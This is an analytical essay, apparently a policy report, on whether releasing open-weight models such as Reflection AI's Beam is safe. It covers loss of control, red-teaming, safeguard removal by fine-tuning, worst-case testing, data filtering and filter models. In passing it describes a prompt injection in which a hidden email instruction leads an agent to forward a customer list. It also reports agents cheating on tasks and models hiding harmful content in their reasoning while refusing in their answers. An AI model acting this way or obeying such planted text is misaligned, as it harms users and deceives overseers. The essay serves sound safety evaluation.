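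Regulators face a similar difficulty, which is the best reason to think open models are harder to regulate as well as to monitor. A regulator that wants a fault fixed in a closed model can send one order to the developer. With Beam, it could order Reflection to publish a correction and known hosting providers to install it, if the law gave it those powers. It would then have to find the people running private copies, some of whom would be abroad.

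### What follows for releasing a model like Beam

Almost everything the researchers claim about the loss of control is true of private copies. Reflection can't see how people use them, suspend the users or make anyone install a correction. For hosted copies, the claims are true of Reflection but not of the hosting provider, which may have as much power over its customers as a closed developer has. The claim about responsibility is true of both kinds of copy, though new laws or contracts could make it clearer who is responsible for what.

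Because of this loss of control, Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers and keep the weights of the top tier private. They would allow open weights for some systems in the lower tiers, where an altered copy could do less harm. They assign each system to the highest tier that any of four measures indicates: its ability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record.

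Beam's tier depends on whether it is judged by ability or by intended use. Its ability might put it in the middle tier, since it trails the best closed models. But Toh and Jain would put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier, and Reflection built Beam for agent work. On a strict reading, Reflection should not have published the weights, and neither should the developers of many other open models that write software. That conclusion goes too far if it rests only on the loss of control, because a model that can't be monitored may still be unable to do much harm.

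Tse and colleagues agree that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but they would still allow open releases. They would set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or suspensions to reduce the risk later. Like Casper and colleagues, they would also test altered versions of the model. Under their rule, Reflection should have published Beam's weights only if a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests posed an acceptable risk without any monitoring.

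## The case that openness makes AI safer

Reflection AI argues in its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, that open systems are "also safer" because "more researchers can identify vulnerabilities, improve safeguards, and contribute to their long-term resilience". On its website, the company traces this belief to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. It argues that technology does best when people can obtain it, make their own versions and question how it works.

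The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called open models essential for academic research, because scientists often need a model's weights to run rigorous experiments. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, considers open development the most effective way to achieve trusted AI. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, write that open weights allow more open research and testing, though most of their paper is about managing the risks.

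Some of these supporters have a commercial stake. Reflection and Red Hat sell services around open systems. Nvidia publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and sells the chips people need to run such models. The academics have less to gain, and they express more reservations in their support.

### Four claims in one

People who call open models safer may mean any of four things, and only some of them concern safety.

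Reflection says in its mission statement that outsiders can inspect and test the model. This matters for safety because if someone discovers that Beam gives dangerous advice when asked in Spanish, and Reflection corrects it, fewer people get hurt. It also matters for security when the fault would let an attacker take control of a company's AI agent.

Another claim is that users keep control of their data and of the model itself. Forlini reports that large companies increasingly choose open models for control over data security and costs, even though many perform worse than closed ones. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Constantin that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". A bank that runs its own copy of Beam doesn't have to send customer records to a vendor, and no vendor can retire the model or change its behaviour overnight. This makes the bank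 more secure if it protects its own machines properly, but it doesn't protect people whom the bank's copy might harm.

Supporters also want Western institutions to have an alternative to Chinese models. Marshall writes that many US companies are already adopting Chinese open models because they cost less. When Forlini checked OpenRouter's rankings, the four companies with the most-used open models were all Chinese, and Nvidia was fifth. Supporters worry about security, since a developer could train a model to write subtly weaker code in certain situations, and about political dependence on a rival state.

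This is an argument for American models more than for open ones, because a closed American model would also reduce reliance on China. Openness matters here because many of these customers want to run and alter the model themselves. Openness also makes Chinese models less worrying, since Western researchers can download them and look for hidden behaviour.

The last claim is that openness spreads power. Reflection wants to ensure superintelligence "is not captured by a few", and Casper and colleagues list decentralising power among the benefits of open weights. This is a political claim, and someone could accept it and still think open models are less safe, because some of the people who gain power will misuse it.

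Beam's open weights also spread power only to a limited extent, because although anyone may alter the model, few could train its successor. According to Forlini, Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal for access to Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre, and then another worth $1 billion.

### Reading weights and reading source code

The comparison with Linux is only partly right, because people can find faults in source code by reading it. Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption software OpenSSL, is an example. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords. The researchers who found the fault in 2014 could point to the faulty lines. The fix compared the claimed length with the real one, and any programmer could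 check the change.

Beam's weights are more like a finished program than its source code, in that nobody can read them to learn how the model works. They are 501 billion unlabelled numbers, and no single one determines whether Beam refuses to write malware. Researchers have to learn how the weights work by running the model, recording the numbers it computes along the way, changing some of them and seeing what happens. Developers usually correct a fault with further training, which alters many weights at once and may damage something else, so they have to test the whole model again.

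Along with the weights, Reflection has published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which runs to about 150 pages and describes how the company selected web pages and code, trained the model for safety and tested it. But a researcher would need the training documents themselves to trace a dangerous answer to the ones Beam learned it from. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of managing these risks will need openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

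Heartbleed also shows a weakness in the argument, for weights as well as code. The faulty code had been public for about two years before anyone reported the problem. Many people could have checked it, but few had the time, the skill and a reason to.

Models seem to have the same problem. The cloud company Ubicloud wrote in 2026 that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It compared the safety of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra with that of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and believed this was the first public study of the three open models' safety. Ubicloud may have missed earlier work, but these were prominent models, and others should have studied them well before a cloud company did.

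### What outsiders can do with open weights

Closed models get a lot of outside testing too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for both open and closed models, and the company has run 19 public red-teaming contests since September 2024, paying more than $1 million in prizes. Red Hat's own example of useful outside testing is work on Amazon's Nova, a closed model. The case for open weights therefore depends on what outsiders can do with the weights that they couldn't do through a closed service.

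The clearest advantage of open weights is that researchers can study a model's internal workings. Researchers had already found that training a model on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced this in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba by adding nine small sets of trainable weights. They compared the numbers the model computed during good and bad answers and found a pattern that distinguished the two.

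Removing this pattern as the model ran largely stopped the bad behaviour. Removing the same pattern also worked on copies that had gone wrong after training on different data, which suggests that the copies had developed a similar internal fault. Of the nine additions, six contributed to bad behaviour in general and two mainly to bad medical advice.

An outsider couldn't have done this experiment through an ordinary closed service, which only accepts and returns text. A closed developer's own staff could, so openness mainly increases the number of people who can do it. Some of them will have worse aims, and a similar method can remove a model's refusals.

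People who run an open model can also see everything it writes before its final answer. Ubicloud found cases where the visible answer refused a request or stayed on task while the model's written reasoning contained a secret or harmful material. A test that graded only the answer would have missed this. A company that shows or stores the reasoning could also leak what the model had apparently kept back. Ubicloud gives this as one reason the open models did worse than Claude, so some of the gap may come from how much reasoning each model exposes.

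Another advantage is that a downloaded model doesn't change, so researchers can return to an earlier version and check whether the next one was an improvement. Reflection ran its Iris safety test on several companies' open models, including some older and newer versions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused or redirected, for example by offering safety advice instead:

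| Older and newer model | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 57.0, then 65.7 | 71.7, then 65.2 | 70.8, then 75.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 52.4, then 63.0 | 69.9, then 67.0 | 75.0, then 81.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash | 24.4, then 59.9 | 36.9, then 77.4 | 51.1, then 77.7 |

DeepSeek's newer model refused far more requests in all three categories, an improvement much too large to be chance. GLM-5.3 refused fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than the version before it, which customers might want to know before upgrading. That drop could be chance, though, because a difference of six or seven points is small for a test with at least 70 harmful messages in each category.

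Reflection competes with all these companies and benefits if their models look unsafe. But anyone with enough hardware can download both versions of GLM and run a similar test, so Reflection's rivals can check the result themselves.

Outsiders can also build new safeguards from open weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI made them by further training its earlier open models, with feedback from the open-source community. A forum for nurses could allow questions about lethal doses that a forum for teenagers forbids, and either could change its policy without retraining the model.

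In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent, and both beat gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger closed model. The scores look low partly because the rule is strict. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time would get all five right only about 47 per cent of the time.

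OpenAI could have built these models without publishing any weights. Publishing them lets a hosting provider run one of the models alongside Beam and adapt it to the provider's own rules. That is a good argument for sharing safeguards, but a weaker one for sharing the most capable models, since a safeguard can be fairly small.

### Outside tests of Beam

Outsiders tested Beam before Reflection released it. The company's job advertisement had left this unclear, but the technical report describes the tests. Gray Swan tested whether Beam resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, obeyed instructions planted in text it was reading, or cheated on tasks. The work included a public contest that rewarded successful attacks. Irregular, a security company, separately evaluated Beam's hacking ability, and outsiders did further red-teaming.

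Such tests are better evidence than a company's tests of its own model. But Reflection arranged them and published the results in its own report, so they are less independent than a study by someone who simply downloaded the weights.

Having the weights isn't always enough to repeat a test, either. Irregular wrote hacking challenges that Reflection used in its own tests, and keeps them private so that no model can memorise the solutions. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private. Other researchers therefore can't check either set of scores without the companies' help.

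Iris, Reflection's own test, should be easier to repeat. Reflection reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Iris was still "soon-to-be open-sourced" when Reflection wrote the technical report, but at least one outside firm appears to have been using it by 1 December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines the firm's own test with four it describes as public. One of these, Iris Safety-AA, is apparently a version of Reflection's test.

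The index also shows how outsiders can use open weights. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself with no filters around them, because a determined attacker would do the same. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, and Hugging Face and Reflection were among its supporters. The launch covered 56 models. Scoring Beam on this version of Iris would come closest to independently repeating Reflection's measurement, although Reflection wrote the questions.

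So far, comparisons of open and closed models have given supporters little evidence for their case. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break, at 11.4 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3 per cent. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 70 per cent chance of breaking the Nvidia model and a 3 per cent chance of breaking OpenAI's.

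Closed models also differ widely from one another. In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent. Openness may not cause the general gap, since the leading closed developers have more money to spend on safety and can put filters around their models. Still, results like these don't show the effect that should be visible by now if public inspection made models much safer.

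By early December, there was no sign of a published case in which an outsider found a safety fault in Beam after its release and Reflection corrected it. The weights had been public for only seven weeks, a short time to study a model this large. Researchers may have reported faults privately, and the tests before release may have led to changes. For now, the claim that public inspection has made Beam safer is a reasonable prediction that no published example supports.

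### Whether a fix helps when old copies survive

Critics point out that if a researcher finds a serious fault and Reflection publishes a corrected Beam, Reflection can't make anyone install it. Open-source software has the same problem, and many servers kept running the faulty version of OpenSSL after the correction came out. But most people who run a server want it to be secure, so they have a reason to update. Whether people running Beam have a reason to update depends on whom the fault harms.

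Suppose a company uses Beam to read its email. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, and Beam follows it. Because the company is the victim, it will want the corrected version as soon as it hears of the problem. Public inspection could work for faults like this much as it does for Linux, and participants in Gray Swan's contest on planted instructions looked for this kind of fault.

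Now suppose a certain phrasing gets Beam to write malware. Someone exploiting this fault won't want a corrected version and will keep the old copy. Finding the fault doesn't take that copy away, but it can still do some good, because hosting providers can install the new version or block the phrasing, and Reflection can avoid the same mistake in its next model. The old copy will also become less attractive as better models appear.

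For deliberate misuse, then, outside scrutiny is most useful before the weights are public. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It then invited outside assessors to review its methods and results, a process that took several weeks. Their recommendations could still change the final tests or the decision to release. But a closed developer could arrange the same review, since it doesn't require public weights.

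Old copies also make it harder to decide when to publish a fault. Security researchers usually tell a software company first and publish the details once a fix is available. If a fault helps people misuse Beam, waiting gives hosting providers time to act, but private copies will still be vulnerable when the details are published, and their owners will then know about the fault. A researcher might reasonably give Reflection and the providers all the details and publish only some of them.

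A researcher can report most faults in a closed model to a single company. A fault in Beam may concern Reflection, Hugging Face, dozens of hosting providers and anyone who has published an altered version, so researchers need a way to reach all of them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a reporting system developed in consultation with Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and organisations that coordinate responses to software faults. The system was still a demonstration at the time.

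## Whether safety training lasts once the weights are public

In Reflection's own Iris test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That score applies only to the files Reflection uploaded on 16 October, not to versions other people make from them. Supporters and critics of open models disagree about how safe those versions can be.

### Why a test of the released model isn't enough

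Beam learned both to refuse requests and to fix software through training that adjusted its weights, and further training can adjust them again. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

One explanation is that safety training hides knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still hold what it learned about that virus from textbooks.

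Beam's refusals changed readily during Reflection's own training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the safety model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent, in relative terms, during reinforcement learning, then fell by 4.4 per cent when Reflection distilled the safety model and the coding model into one. Compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent in the first stage and rose by 9.9 per cent in the second. Reflection was trying to preserve the refusals throughout, but a firm that fine-tunes Beam on sales emails, for example, probably won't be considering them.

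Refusals can also make a dangerous model look safer than a less dangerous one. Suppose one model could correctly answer 60 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions but refuses 95 per cent of them, whatever their difficulty, and so scores 3 per cent. A second model never refuses but can answer only 10 per cent correctly, so it scores 10 per cent. The first model may well be the safer one on a closed service, but it is much more dangerous as a download, because a user who removes its refusals gets correct answers to 60 per cent of the questions.

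Tests of a service that puts a filter around Beam have a similar problem. They measure Beam and the filter together, but a private copy can run without the filter.

### Testing an altered copy before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can find out what an altered version could do by altering a copy on its own machines and testing it. The developer never publishes this copy.

The developer can learn more by making several modified copies of the model and giving them and the original the same tests. A copy that no longer refuses requests shows what knowledge the model already contains. Another, with extra training in a dangerous subject, shows what a well-funded group could add. A third, fine-tuned on an ordinary task such as customer service calls, shows whether honest customers are likely to damage the safeguards by accident.

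A high score on these tests shows that the altered copy can do something dangerous, but a low score doesn't show that it can't, because a cleverer attacker might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower limit on the worst-case risk. A developer can reduce this problem by using testers with more money, data and skill than a real attacker is likely to have.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

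OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe altering the larger of the two models, which has 117 billion weights. They made one copy that almost never refused, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They left out a third hazard that OpenAI's risk framework covers, AI that improves itself, because the model was far below the danger level.

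They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. A model reaches OpenAI's existing threshold for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

The team compared the altered copies with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It also compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology results came from four main tests:

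| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and about level with the three open models |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, and one point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts, and slightly above DeepSeek |
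| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts, but clearly above the other open models |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so a developer that tested only that version would not have measured the model's knowledge.

o3 scored higher than the altered copy on every test except the one on hands-on knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more knowledge tests. On average, the altered copy did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek. According to OpenAI, when SecureBio also considered longer tasks, it judged the altered copy less reliable and less thorough than o3.

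The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered copy scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without help. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches.

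OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered copies had not reached the High level in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

### The outside review and the limits of the study

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

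Some of these changes affected the experiment itself. OpenAI added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, used unpublished material to write a new test of that skill, and replaced an outdated virology test. It declined to try several answers and keep the best one on every test, because it expected little gain. The reviewers were independent of the team, but OpenAI chose them and decided which advice to follow.

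Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their training sets were fairly small and their agent tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might make the model more capable than they did. They also didn't train the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, and some results were too noisy to distinguish two similar models.

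The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the danger of gpt-oss, because the team didn't give those models the same extra training. With that training, Kimi K2 might have matched the altered gpt-oss on more of the tests.

Reflection could use OpenAI's method on Beam, but OpenAI's reassuring results for gpt-oss don't apply to Beam. Beam is newer than gpt-oss and has more than four times as many weights. Reflection also spent four weeks training it on long agent tasks, which should have improved the general skills that gpt-oss lacked on hacking tasks. For hacking, Beam's abilities may therefore matter more than whether its refusals last.

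### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A user can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models were the same except that some learned from data without the biology that might help someone build a weapon.

The team first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training stage contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier read the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

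The filtered models scored far lower on questions about the dangerous topics, and on the stricter of two question formats they did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the missing biology back, using up to 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the filtered models were still resistant to relearning it. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in earlier research, a few hundred steps or fewer had undone safeguards added after the main training.

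These results are impressive, but 10,000 steps is not many. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can afford that can probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. This matters for an agent like Beam, which can search the web. But a person could use the same search engine without Beam, so Beam may add little when the information is easy to find.

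Filtering also works better for removing facts than for removing willingness to help. A model needs specific knowledge to advise on growing a virus, and a developer can remove the documents that contain it. But filtering would do almost nothing against invoice fraud, because any model that can write a polite business letter can write one asking a customer to pay into a new account.

#### Evidence for and against filtering

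OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data for harmful content, especially about biological weapons, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

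The two studies may not conflict. A model trained on half as much biology text can still learn most of the subject, because important facts appear in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues, however, removed almost everything their search flagged, including a lot of harmless text.

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering training data can work, but that the results may depend on how a developer does it. The effect seems to last when the developer removes a whole field of science, and filtering seems to do less for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing. They consider it an open question whether filtering could limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The review doesn't independently confirm *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and Casper led both papers.

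Li, Tang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) that a clean dataset may not be enough, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something unsafe. They propose inserting short comments about safety throughout the training text, so that the model learns to check what it has just read or written.

#### What Beam learned

Reflection also filtered Beam's training data, but mostly for other purposes. The filters it names removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and none of them would have removed a textbook chapter on growing viruses. Reflection says future filtering will target individual kinds of harm.

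Beam's test scores suggest that it learned a lot of this material. It scored 61 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses and other organisms that worry biosecurity experts. A score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions from their own field. The test doesn't show that Beam could guide someone through a real experiment, but it does show that Beam's safety in this area can't depend on a lack of knowledge.

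Reflection can't fix this in the copies people already have. It could filter the data for its next model, but doing the same for Beam would require repeating the main training, which took over three weeks on more than 6,000 chips. Filtering also might not work as well at Beam's scale. Beam has about 73 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on about 43 times as much text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

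### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer can also try to make unwanted knowledge harder to recover after the model has learned it. One method, called circuit breaking, changes the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The developer trains the model to keep these numbers as they were for harmless text, but to push them towards values unrelated to the original ones for dangerous text, so that they no longer represent what the text means.

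A related method adds a simulated attacker during training. The attacker alters the model's internal numbers to bring back the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite the changes.

O'Brien and colleagues tried both methods on their unfiltered model. At first the methods worked about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning soon undid them, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The protection from either method could be lost by accident, for example when a museum fine-tunes its copy of a model on exhibition guides.

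Unlike models protected only by filtering, models trained with circuit breaking struggled to answer questions about dangerous biology even when given the relevant passage. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection against several attacks, but no combination the team tried withstood all of them. The team also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the filtered models' test scores.

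A newer idea takes advantage of the separate blocks in mixture-of-experts models like Beam. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving dangerous knowledge into particular blocks that a developer can then remove. The table shows scores before and after, in per cent, on the weapons-knowledge test WMDP and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | Dangerous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
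|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2, then 32.4 | 82.4, then 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4, then 29.6 | 85.0, then 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9, then 33.6 | 74.3, then 68.7 |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test, so the method removed most of what the first test measures, while lowering general knowledge scores by 4 to 6 points. An older method, RMU, reduced general knowledge less on all three models but left more of the dangerous knowledge in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. These scores alone don't show whether fine-tuning would restore the dangerous knowledge. If it wouldn't, Reflection could use the method on a later version of Beam without repeating the main training, though the original weights would still be in circulation.

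Casper and colleagues think developers can realistically aim only to make harmful fine-tuning difficult and expensive. That would stop some people, but its value is limited if one skilled group can fine-tune the model once and publish the modified weights.

### Separate filter models

A hosting provider can filter requests and answers with a second model. The main advantage is that fine-tuning Beam doesn't change the filter. If a firm accidentally damages Beam's refusals while teaching it to write sales emails, the filter will still catch many of the requests that Beam used to refuse.

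Providers can use OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models to label text according to a written policy. The provider's software can then use the label to block a message or send it to a person. The provider can also read the model's reasoning, which helps when a customer complains about a blocked request.

These filters make a fair number of mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 score of 79.3 per cent on ToxicChat, a public test based on people's messages to a chatbot. F1 combines the share of toxic messages that the filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If those shares were equal, the filter would miss about a fifth of the toxic messages, and about a fifth of its warnings would be wrong.

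OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from a policy. The reasoning also takes time and computing power, so in its own products OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which messages the reasoning model should check. Sometimes it runs the slower check in the background so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if the check finds something unsafe. A hosting provider could do the same with Beam, but a few harmful answers might reach users before the provider can step in.

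Since a hosting provider's filter does nothing about private copies, a developer shouldn't count it when deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

### What a convincing test of Beam would contain

The test should measure what Beam can do without its safeguards. Reflection's published biology scores give some idea of this. On World-Class Biology, a test of advanced research problems, Beam scored 37.9 per cent and refused 4.9 per cent of the time. Leaving out the refusals raises its score to 39.8 per cent, so they didn't hide much ability on this test. But this calculation assumes Beam would have done equally well on the questions it refused, and it doesn't show what extra training might add. Testing an altered copy of Beam would address both limitations.

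The testers should alter the same weights that the public will get, and test the altered model with and without web access. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which is reasonable if the remaining changes are small.

Multiple-choice questions aren't enough to measure dangerous capabilities, because a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The most informative tests in OpenAI's study asked models to find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. For hacking, the testers could use simulated networks and allow many attempts, since someone running a private copy can retry as often as they like.

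The results also need a baseline, which can be human experts or existing models. Reflection used existing models when it rated Beam's risks. To make the comparison fair, testers should alter the other open models in the same way. They should also set a date for the comparison. When OpenAI began its study, DeepSeek R1 was the main open-weight rival to gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before the study ended, which made gpt-oss look like less of an advance, although it hadn't become any safer.

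The developer should write down its threshold before it sees the results, because otherwise it may be tempted to explain away a bad score. "Better than an expert" would no longer work as a threshold for every test, because Beam and all 12 models Reflection compared it with beat the expert reference on the pathogen test. A useful threshold would describe a task that matters in a real attack and that current models still mostly fail.

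Suppose Reflection chose a test of errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, and decided to publish the weights only if it was 95 per cent confident that the altered copy's true score was below 40 per cent. If the copy scored 33 per cent on 200 questions, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points, so Beam would narrowly pass. If it got the same score on 100 questions, the margin would be about 9 points, and Reflection would have to test further or hold back the weights.

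Outsiders should review the plan while Reflection can still change it, as they did for gpt-oss, and some of them should run their own tests. Reflection could then publish the threshold, the scores of the original and altered copies, and the recommendations it rejected. It would not need to publish the altered copies or explain how it made them.

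## How much risk Beam adds to what was already available

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. If a criminal removes Beam's refusals and uses it to write malware, but could have done the same a week earlier with GLM-5.2, which was already free to download, Beam has made little difference. The idea became central to the 2024 debate among researchers and US officials over whether the government should restrict open-weight models.

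The argument for releasing Beam on these grounds is that withholding it would have barely hindered criminals and would have deprived honest users of a useful model. Before 16 October, people could already download several models that did as well as Beam or better on most published tests, and nobody can take those copies back.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking, and loss of control (a model acting against its operators' restrictions). A Limited rating means that, compared with similar open-weight models, Beam doesn't materially help attackers more than defenders or add to existing threats. The rating doesn't establish that the existing risk is acceptable. Read literally, it would allow a company to release a model that could help build a weapon, as long as similar open models could already help as much.

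### Beam and its rivals in October 2026

Reflection compared Beam with seven other open-weight models. The table shows three of the tests, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Active weights per token | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 90.6 | 74.2 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 88.3 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 88.2 | 61.0 | 42.3 |
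| Qwen 3.8 Max | 95 billion | 86.6 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 81.0 | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 80.1 | 43.3 | 36.0 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 63.8 | not reported | 29.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 56.4 | not reported | 26.7 |

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and DeepSWE consists of original software engineering tasks. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many academic subjects, and the models here answered them without tools.

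Beam and GLM-5.2 are effectively tied on the two coding tests. In October Reflection reported a score of 44.4 for Beam on DeepSWE, just above GLM-5.2, and in November it reported 43.3, just below. Reflection notes that scores on long agent tasks can vary by a point or two between runs. Beam clearly leads on some other tests, such as AutomationBench, which tests office work across several applications and on which Beam scored 39.3 to GLM-5.2's 26.2.

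The five models above Beam in the table are all Chinese, and the two below it are American. The table doesn't include Muse Spark Open, which Meta released a day before Beam's weights and calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights for each token. Marshall reports that, by each company's own scores, neither it nor Beam matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench. Reflection's safety comparisons include an earlier and smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer, but not Muse Spark Open, so they don't show what Beam added to the American models available on 15 October.

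Beam is also well behind the leading open-weight models on an independent index from Artificial Analysis that combines several tests of general ability. According to FutureSearch, Beam scored 30, ranking tenth among open-weight models, and the leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

These results support the case for release if general ability is a good guide to dangerous ability, but it is only a rough guide. For example, Kimi K3 beats Beam by 8 points on Terminal-Bench but scores slightly lower than Beam on a test of laboratory work with viruses.

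### Tests of dangerous ability

Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models on biology. Scores are again in per cent:

| What the test covers | Beam | Beam's rank out of 13 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5 | 8th | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Laboratory work with viruses | 52.0 | Joint 3rd | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0 | 1st | 61.0 (Beam) |
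| Designing DNA fragments that can be joined together | 82.1 | 11th | 100 (three models) |
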